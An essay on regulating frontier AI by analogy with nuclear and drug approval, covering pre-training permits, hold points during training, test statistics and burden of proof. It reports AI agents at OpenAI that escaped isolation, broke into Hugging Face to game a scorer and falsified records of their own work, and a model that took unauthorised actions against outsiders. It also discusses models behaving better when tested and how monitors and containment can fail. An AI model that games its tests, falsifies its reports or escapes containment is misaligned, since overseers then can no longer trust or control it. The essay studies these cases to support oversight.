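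The example has limits as evidence for a gate before pretraining. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its post-training, so the result may not carry over to a filter on pretraining data. Moonshot also learned the size of the effect only by measuring finished models. Before training, a regulator could have approved the filter and asked for a trial on a small model, but could not have known that the final score would be 81. Once the weights are public, anyone with the removed material can try to train the skill back in.

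The developer can also commit to its tests before it sees any results. The plan should specify which dangerous abilities the testers will look for, who will do the testing, and what tools and prompts they will use, because weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. It should also set rules for when to test checkpoints and give each test a stopping rule, such as "pause if the model completes this cyber range". A developer that writes the rule after seeing the score will be tempted to set the threshold just above it.

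All of this depends on someone at the company being able and willing to stop the run. A regulator can interview the people in charge, check that they have the authority to halt training without the sales department's approval, and watch them rehearse doing so. It can also compare the developer's earlier forecasts with what happened. If the team has repeatedly underestimated its models, the regulator has good reason to demand wider margins.

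### A one-page submission

The table uses invented figures to show what a developer might submit before a run. The losses would be measured on a test set that the regulator holds.

| Item | The developer's statement | What the regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining on 75,000 chips at one site, over about 116 days; up to 10²⁶ FLOP of post-training | Chip counts and electricity use |
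| Forecast | Loss of 0.70 to 0.72, from eight small runs with the same recipe; a range for the capability index after post-training | The small runs, and errors in the developer's past forecasts |
| Assumed ability | Can break into a well-defended company network without help | Whether this goes far enough beyond the best existing model |
| Data | List of sources; material on cyberattacks and dangerous pathogens removed | Samples of the data, and a trial of the filter on a small model |
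| Security | Weights stay encrypted on the site; 12 named staff have access | An attempted break-in by hired experts |
| Containment | No internet connection during training or tests | An attempted escape by the strongest existing model |
| Tests | Named tests for hacking, biology and evasion of monitoring, half of them run by outsiders | Whether the tests are hard enough, and whether the testers are free |
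| Stopping rules | Pause if the loss leaves the forecast range, a test passes its stated level, or containment fails | A rehearsal, timed from the order to the halt |
| People | One accountable director; three people who can each stop the run | Interviews and records of past decisions |
| Open questions | Effect of the new reinforcement learning methods on hacking; answer due before post-training | Whether the question can safely wait |

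The last row follows the nuclear practice of permitting construction while named questions are still unresolved. Developers would probably like to leave this row blank more than any other, and a regulator should be suspicious if they do.

Approval would confirm that the developer had secured the site, tested its precautions against an assumed severe case, and promised to stop in stated circumstances. It would also put a dated forecast on record, which outsiders could later compare with the result. A regulator could refuse on specific grounds, such as a successful break-in, so the developer would know what to fix.

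Approval would not establish that the finished model would be safe or lack any particular ability. It also would not cover runs too small to need permission, and that gap may be large. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

The regulator would also need to guard against the pressure that the unions predicted at Fermi 1. After a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a run, it will argue that retraining on cleaner data would cost too much. The permission should therefore state that the developer trains at its own risk, and that its spending will not count in favour of letting anyone use the model.

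## Where could hold points go during training and internal use?

A permission granted before training relies on forecasts and promises. Hold points later in the run would let a regulator check both against the model while the developer can still change its plans. Nuclear operators go through similar checks when they commission a reactor.

### How a reactor reaches full power

After a new reactor first reaches criticality, operators hold it at almost no power and measure how strongly the control rods slow the chain reaction. They then raise power in stages, often pausing at around 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of full power. At each stage they compare the heat in the core, the coolant temperatures and the behaviour of the safety systems with the designers' predictions, and they sometimes shut the reactor down on purpose to see how the plant responds. Reviewers examine the results before operators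 raise the power again. If a measurement falls outside its permitted range, operators hold the power steady or reduce it until engineers can explain the result.

The steps are useful because mistakes at low power do less harm. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, the decay heat just after a shutdown from full power is about 200 megawatts. After a shutdown from 5 percent power, it is at most about 10 megawatts, so a weak cooling pump matters much less.

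An AI developer can copy part of this procedure by stopping at a checkpoint, testing it, and returning to an earlier one if the results are bad. But AI has no equivalent of "percent of full power". Doubling the training compute does not double the danger, and nobody knows where the scale ends. Returning to an earlier checkpoint also cannot undo what the model has already done to other people's computers.

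### The break-in of July 2026

That last problem happened in July 2026, when AI agents (models working on tasks by themselves with software tools) broke into Hugging Face from inside OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest independent account.

On 8 July, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents, powered by several models, on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. The company meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face, though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

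A flaw in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They also tried to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small successful falsifications.

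METR's figures are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the agents' activity was also missing from the data.

A gate at release would not have stopped this. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the main participant was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, the day after the experiment began. Even a careful review of the product could easily have missed behaviour that arose when hundreds of agents worked together inside the company's research systems.

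OpenAI also had an earlier opportunity to stop. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal service the agents misused failed on 4 July, and that OpenAI began handling the failure as a security incident on 5 July. A rule against starting large experiments on systems with an unresolved security incident might have delayed the runs of 8 July.

The damage was small, but Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argues that a more capable swarm with similar motives could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over computers across the entire internet. Amodei is making this forecast as the head of a rival company, though he adds that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

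### Six places to stop

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that already call for tests during training, as well as before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development. A regulator could turn these tests and conditions into hold points. The table sketches one way to do this, requiring the regulator's own consent only for the steps that are hardest to reverse.

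| Hold point | What testers examine | Who decides | If the model or its safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set multiples of compute | Dangerous abilities of the checkpoint; loss compared with the forecast | The developer's safety staff, or the regulator if a result is outside the forecast | Training stops, or resumes from an earlier checkpoint with changes |
| A measured capability level | Whether security and monitoring are strong enough for the new level | Regulator | Work continues only in environments that meet the stricter standard |
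| Before large-scale reinforcement learning | Results of smaller runs; flaws in the graders | Regulator, on the basis of a safety case | The large run waits while smaller runs continue |
| Before tools or internet access | Containment, under attack from the developer's strongest model | Security staff who do not report to the research team; the regulator checks their work | The tools stay off |
| Before staff use the model | Whether it evades restrictions or hides what it is doing | Regulator or an evaluator it recognises | The model stays in its isolated environment |
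| Before automated researchers use it | Whether it sabotages research; whether people can follow its work | Regulator | It may do other work, but not help to build its successor |

Compute is the easiest of these triggers to apply because the developer can schedule the stops in advance. According to a summary titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first safety framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. ("Effective" compute also counts gains from better algorithms.) Anthropic had chosen wider intervals. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues for the closer spacing because the ability to learn a task from examples in a prompt had emerged fully within a fivefold increase in compute. A dangerous change might therefore occur within a threefold increase.

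Testing at each doubling leaves a long gap at the end of a run, though. In a 116-day run at constant speed, tests would fall on about days 7, 15, 29 and 58, and the model would then train for another 58 days before the next test. A regulator that used doublings would also want to set a maximum number of days between tests.

With a capability trigger, a developer doesn't have to guess when a danger will appear, but the trigger works only if the developer keeps testing. OpenAI used one in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general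 goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

The wording "cannot rule out" is important because a developer that had to stop only after proving a model was dangerous could keep going for weeks while the evidence was unclear. OpenAI needed more than three weeks to settle the question.

ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal, signed by Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, to apply such triggers to the whole industry. At each successive threshold, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal leaves open both the threshold and how to pass.

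Reinforcement learning probably deserves the strictest hold point during training, because the model is then taking actions, often with tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new abilities emerge at each level. Smaller runs would be the closest equivalent to a reactor's low-power tests. If the model games its grader in a small run, the developer can fix the grader before starting a run that uses a hundred times as much compute.

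A developer can grant permission to use tools and the internet one job at a time. OpenAI did roughly this after the break-in, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It then restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed the jobs individually to decide which could safely resume.

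### What a pause costs

Suppose that a developer has 100,000 chips, which would each rent for $2 an hour. Leaving them idle costs

100,000 × $2 × 24 = $4.8 million a day.

A three-day test would cost $14.4 million. If the developer could use the chips for other work worth 80 percent as much, the loss would fall to $0.96 million a day, or about $2.9 million for the test.

An even cheaper option during pretraining is to keep training while testers examine a copy of the checkpoint, then discard the extra training if the copy fails. If three days of training cost $14.4 million and the copy has a 10 percent chance of failing, the expected waste from a three-day test is $1.44 million, which makes frequent tests affordable. Parallel testing is much riskier during reinforcement learning because the model keeps acting while the testers work. A regulator could reasonably allow it in pretraining but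 require a full stop during reinforcement learning.

Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use roughly 20 percent as much computing as the models they monitor. Monitoring models on all 100,000 chips would cost about as much as renting another 20,000 chips, again $0.96 million a day. Five days of monitoring would cost as much as leaving all the chips idle for one day.

### OpenAI's internal gates

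By November, OpenAI had turned its response to the break-in into a three-stage system, which it set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, a model starts in research, moves to internal deployment and may finally reach the public. Before each move, it must pass a safety review that assesses both the model and the safeguards.

In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containment because it does not trust current training methods to prevent harm by themselves. Frontier models train without internet access, behind several layers of isolation that teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to breach. Monitors watch everything the frontier models produce.

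Internal deployment greatly increases risk because it gives the model access to the internet, staff messages on Slack and OpenAI's source code. The model must first pass tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and of how easily people can monitor it. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of staff using Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model would behave in ordinary work. Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of Astra before wider internal use.

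Before a public release, OpenAI runs further evaluations, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and re-examines the alerts from internal use. Those alerts provide the release review with evidence from real work that a short laboratory test cannot supply.

The company can also halt work between reviews. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job in which a model produces output. The system stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system goes down. Researchers do not have to build a stop function into each experiment, because the system acts on the shared software that runs the models.

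OpenAI had already paused its work twice before it published this system:

- **August.** OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones.
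- **September.** On 20 September, an agent in training used a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers.

Most of the delay in the September incident came after a person had begun checking the alert. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and the check began three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Rules OpenAI had published in August required staff to pause any activity behind a highest-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert belonged to that class, they missed the deadline by about two hours. A 35-second switch would barely have helped, because the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to use it.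 OpenAI has since made the halt automatic if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

These reviews have most of the parts of a nuclear hold point, but the developer gives itself permission. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that now examine its models and safeguards from inside, but OpenAI still gives the permission. The pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes accept delay, but they came after a public embarrassment and a new security failure, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a rival were ahead and the warning signs were ambiguous. Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules"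 and wants Congress to replace those rules with mandatory requirements.

### Why two tests may be little better than one

Each hold point is only as good as its tests, and a second test helps much less if it has the same weakness as the first. Suppose two tests each catch 70 percent of dangers. If they fail independently, both miss only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), compared with 30 percent if they miss the same dangers.

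Now suppose that 20 percent of dangers are invisible to both tests, perhaps because both rely on transcripts that the model can falsify. To catch 70 percent overall, each test must catch 87.5 percent of the visible dangers. The share that both tests miss is then

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² = 0.2125,

or about 21 percent, more than twice as much. A third test with the same blind spot would only reduce this to about 20 percent, while a third independent test would have cut the original 9 percent to 2.7.

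This is a practical worry because transcripts were falsified in July. A regulator would do better to read the agents' transcripts alongside evidence the agents cannot edit, such as network records kept on a separate system, than to have a second team read the same transcripts.

### A wait before a model helps build its successor

The last hold point in the table is the most debated. It corresponds to the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed in November, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Amodei wants to distinguish mundane uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from models that build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. The wait would give people time to study each new model before it influences the next.

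The restriction covers only one use of the model, so the developer could presumably still sell it and use it for safety research. The wait would therefore cost far less than leaving chips idle for 90 days, which would cost $432 million in the earlier example. But the restriction would also be harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to distinguish safety research from capability research when the same engineers may do both.

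Anthropic has voluntarily begun a smaller version of this. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable models.

For some critics, even 90 days is too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the idea but estimates how much time it would buy, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty:

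| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

So the wait delays the first milestone by roughly its own length, and the second by up to about twice that. The figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, it would apply only to "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

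Lifland would prefer a longer wait, along with caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, whereas Amodei thinks good choices can make it very small without a pause. Two months of close study of each model could therefore be very valuable on Amodei's view, but would be a minor gain on Lifland's.

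The opposite complaint is that waiting puts a company too far behind its competitors. The best evidence comes from Amodei himself, who calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that bound all American companies would remove most of the disadvantage among them, but not against developers abroad.

Some reformers wanted a longer wait than Amodei proposed, with three to nine months of public use before a model could do internal research. A few weeks before Amodei made his proposal, Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubted that public use would reveal the risks of giving a model access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems, but thought short delays for safety testing were a reasonable compromise. Lorica also asked who would set the criteria, and whether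 using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as self-improvement.

Lorica's objection points to a weakness in any fixed wait. A reactor's operators raise the power because the measurements match the predictions, not because 60 days have passed. Unless the agency extends it, Amodei's wait ends even if nobody has learned anything about the model. The 1938 drug law similarly let a company start selling once the deadline had passed. Amodei's wait would become a proper hold point if the developer also had to pass stated tests before the model could begin research, with the 60 days as a minimum.

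## What evidence would justify permission to deploy a model?

A deployment gate needs a criterion, and regulators of hazardous industries define theirs partly in numbers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 intolerable for a worker. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who did not choose to work near the hazard. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies similar figures to nuclear accidents and has a separate target for accidents that kill at least 100 people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) focuses on core damage, in which the fuel overheats enough to start breaking up.

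| Regulator | Risk | Upper limit or benchmark, per year | Level below which inspectors rarely press for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| ONR | Death of a person off the site, from accidents | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| ONR | Accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
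| NRC | Core damage, for each reactor | 1 in 10,000 | — |
| NRC | Large early release of radioactivity, for each reactor | 1 in 100,000 | — |

Most of these figures guide regulators' judgement and are not legal limits. The legal duty in Britain is to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. Since a 1949 court case, this has meant adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

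Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. That is 0.01 expected deaths a year. An extra pump that halved the risk would save 0.005 deaths a year, or 0.2 over 40 years. If planners value preventing a death at £2 million, the pump is worth £400,000. A £1 million pump would cost two and a half times its benefit. An inspector might still insist on it, because British regulators sometimes expect operators to spend up to about ten times the benefit when the risk is high.

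Nobody can do the same calculation for an AI model, because nobody has a figure to replace the 1 in 100,000. Part of the duty could still apply. British inspectors often start by asking whether the operator follows established good practice, which they can do without a probability. An AI regulator could ask why a developer lacks a safeguard that its competitors use, though this would only bring every company up to the standard of the most careful one.

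### Where the probabilities come from

Nuclear engineers calculate the chance of a rare accident from the chances of more common failures, using a diagram called a fault tree. Take a plant whose emergency cooling needs electricity and at least one of two pumps. If the power fails on 1 occasion in 1,000 and each pump on 1 in 100, the chance that cooling fails when needed is about

0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0011.

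If a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, this sequence damages the core about once in 900,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. If a tenth of pump failures have a shared cause, such as a bad batch of bearings, the chance that cooling fails nearly doubles, to about 0.0021.

The inputs come from decades of records. Operators regularly test their standby pumps, and many plants use similar pumps, so engineers can count the failures. They can also compare the final result with history. Accidents have badly damaged the cores of five large power reactors (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the NRC's benchmark. The comparison is rough because it mixes old and new designs, but it gives engineers a reason to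 distrust a much lower calculated rate.

A frontier model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, so nobody can take out the part that refuses to help with a bioweapon and test it ten thousand times on its own, as engineers can with a pump. Models also have short operating histories, because developers replace their leading models every few months.

The closest equivalent to a fault tree for AI models is still a research programme. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour from a trained model's structure, without observing an example of it. If that worked, it would be a better basis for permission than any number of tests. Winer calls it a "hoped-for pipeline", and several of its ingredients do not exist yet.

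### What a clean test record can show

Without a way to calculate the failure rate, a regulator has to infer it from trials. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

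(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses. To lower that bound to one failure in a billion uses, testers would need 3 billion trials with no failures. Testers can afford to ask short questions in enormous numbers, but not to run long tasks that often. Three million hacking trials at $50 each, roughly what one of GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins on Zero Energy cost, would come to $150 million and, even with no failures, would only support a bound of one in a million.

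Nuclear regulators have the same problem. Showing that core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, which is more than the world's reactors have accumulated. Regulators cannot wait that long, so they rely on fault trees.

The formula also gives too low a bound when trials aren't independent or testers miss failures. If testers write 3,000 prompts by varying 100 templates, they may have little more than 100 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 3 percent. If they notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles, because it becomes 3/(*nd*), where *d* is the share that they detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three cases but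 overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth case only while gathering material for METR.

Deliberate attackers weaken the evidence much more. The formula assumes that trials are a random sample of future use, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that fail. If a model's safeguards fail on 1 random attempt in 1,000, somebody who can make 3,000 random attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting through. Real attackers also learn from their attempts and publish what works. They also undermine a calculation that multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards, because they will look for a request that defeats both.

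Conditions can also change. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of tests and training and found no others as severe. Yet Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, with internet access on and safeguards off, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against outsiders in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. The two figures are not comparable as rates, because the model probably had no opportunity to do such harm in most of the 481 million transcripts. A developer could still quote the larger number to make a model seem very safe.

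Test results are especially hard to rely on when a model can tell it is being tested, because it may behave better than it would in use. In that case, more tests of the same kind add very little evidence. In March, METR (2026) gave this as its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Developers try to compensate by combining methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each has shortcomings.

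### Why drug approval works with small samples

Drug regulators often approve a medicine after trials on a few thousand patients. Such trials can no more rule out a fatal side effect in 1 patient in 1,000 than 3,000 clean tests can rule out an equally rare failure in a model. Drug approval still works tolerably well, and *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines why and compares it with frontier AI.

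In approval regulation, they argue, the tests and the veto reinforce each other. Because the regulator demands more evidence than the company would, the company runs more tests than it otherwise would. It also has an incentive to behave well, since its future profits depend on approvals for drugs it hasn't finished developing. The trials proceed in phases, from basic toxicity in healthy volunteers to safety and effectiveness in patients. Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions behind this system:

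| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | A particular molecule | Fine-tuning and added tools alter the risk, so it is unclear what counts as new |
| Identifiable companies | A sponsor files the application | Original developers are well known; those who modify or deploy models are less so |
| Tests that measure risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, with established statistics | Few agreed indicators of catastrophe; some harms that nobody has imagined |
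| Visible testing | Registered trials, often in regulated clinics | Private tests with uneven records |
| Visible development | Insurers and licensed providers make secret sales hard | Data-centre operators can notice large runs, but small or foreign ones may escape attention |
| Supporting institutions | A manageable number of companies; doctors and courts | Professional standards and legal duties that are still forming |

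They considered enforcement and the lack of well-defined, measurable risks the greatest obstacles. The lack of defined risks matters more for evidence. A toxicologist knows to check the liver, but AI testers can only try the scenarios they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Thieves can also copy and use a failed model, unlike a failed drug that sits on a shelf, and one copy can do damage far from whoever released it.

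Since 2024, the comparison has held up better for some risks than for others. Testers can now measure hacking ability fairly well on AISI's cyber ranges, so a regulator could set a meaningful criterion for it. Misalignment is still much closer to what Carpenter and Ezell described.

They did not conclude that approval is impossible for AI. American drug law began in 1906 without a veto over most medicines, and regulators, statisticians and doctors took decades to develop the present system. But they recognised that learning this way is difficult with AI because the worst harms might be hard to recover from. Drug regulation also has weaknesses. They cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. A regulator that accepts thin evidence because a company promises more should expect that some of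 the promised evidence will not be produced.

### What METR made of Anthropic's safety argument

The closest thing to a safety case for current models is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Its argument about misalignment makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment which Anthropic has not noticed is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The claim about unnoticed misalignment rests on evidence from earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of them. Anthropic judges that each of these four lines of evidence makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". That combined judgment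 is weak if several of them could fail for the same reason, for example because a model deceives its testers.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

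Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on Anthropic's previous report. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the report's evidence didn't establish this. It objected, for example, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. A nuclear regulator would not normally grant permission on this basis. It judges the operator's case, and if the case doesn't support the conclusion, the operator has to write a better one, even if the conclusion is probably right.

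The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also gets weaker with each generation. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the existing trend. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

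Arguments that rely on safeguards have a different weakness, since the safeguards may not be working. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap concerning chemical and biological weapons that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A permission that relied on those classifiers would have rested on a false assumption during that time.

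The public can scrutinise only some of the evidence, because much of it is commercially valuable. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A regulator could read such evidence in confidence, as inspectors do in other industries, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator's judgement.

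### Who has to prove what

Evidence about frontier models is usually inconclusive, so the decision to permit deployment will often depend on who has the burden of proof. In October, METR judged the evidence about a model far from adequate, but its best guess was that the risk was low. A regulator that shared this view could refuse permission if the developer had to show that the model was safe, but the government would lose if it had to show that the model was dangerous. Likewise, 3,000 tests without a failure are too few for a developer to prove a failure rate of one in a million, but they give the government no failure to present to a judge.

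Anthropic's leaked draft bill put the burden of proof on the government. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the full test. TechSpot adds that no other federal body could have suspended the model.

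Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the judge would have decided every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not mention the harm that leaving the model in use might cause. Commerce also could not have set standards for what counts as a safe model.

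Under the ONR target for large accidents, by contrast, a nuclear operator has to show that the yearly chance of killing 100 or more people is below 1 in 100,000. An AI model with a 1 percent chance of causing 100,000 deaths in its first year would exceed that limit a thousandfold and have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, but a judge might reasonably find that nothing was imminent. A test of imminence is therefore a poor fit for hazardous-industry regulation, which exists largely to prevent unlikely accidents.

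Anthropic's approach has merit. In June the company had lost the use of two models because of a letter that did not explain the danger, and a court that demands evidence protects well against that. Hashim recognises this motive but thinks it led Anthropic to protect itself at the expense of safety. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei accepted the company could have handled the draft better. Amodei's November plan, which included a power to block risky training, went considerably further.

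Putting the whole burden of proof on the developer has costs too. Suppose that a release is worth $100 million a day to the developer and its users, and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A 30-day delay then costs $3 billion, and is worthwhile if the extra work lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.3 percentage points. That is a modest reduction if the model's risk might be several percent, but it is impossible if the risk is already below 0.3 percent. No developer can prove that a model's risk is as low as one in a million, so a regulator that required such proof would refuse safe models along with dangerous ones.

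Legislators could split the burden of proof between the developer and the regulator. The developer would have to produce specified evidence, such as tests by outsiders and a demonstration that the safeguards work, and an argument that this evidence justifies deployment. If evidence was missing or the argument had a serious gap, the regulator could refuse permission without proving that deployment would cause a disaster. It would have to explain the gap in writing, as ONR does, and a court could review whether the explanation was reasonable.

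### Limited release as a source of evidence

A developer that cannot get enough evidence from laboratory tests can release the model to a few users and monitor the results. OpenAI did this with a 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 for around 20 companies, though the public does not know what officials learned from it. Suppose that 20 companies each use a model 500,000 times a day for 13 days, or 130 million times in all, and that monitors able to catch every serious failure find none. By the 3/*n* formula, the serious failure rate is below about 1 in 43 million. If general release brought a billion uses a day, there could still be up to about 23 serious failures daily.

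More generally, if a stage with no failures is followed by one that is *k* times larger, the formula allows for up to 3*k* failures in the larger stage, so a tenfold expansion could bring 30. That is acceptable if a failure means a rude answer or a lost file, but not if it could mean an epidemic. Limited release also tends to select well-behaved users, so the regulator would want hired attackers among them. Limited release works only while the developer can withdraw the model, so a company that plans to publish its weights would have to host the model first.

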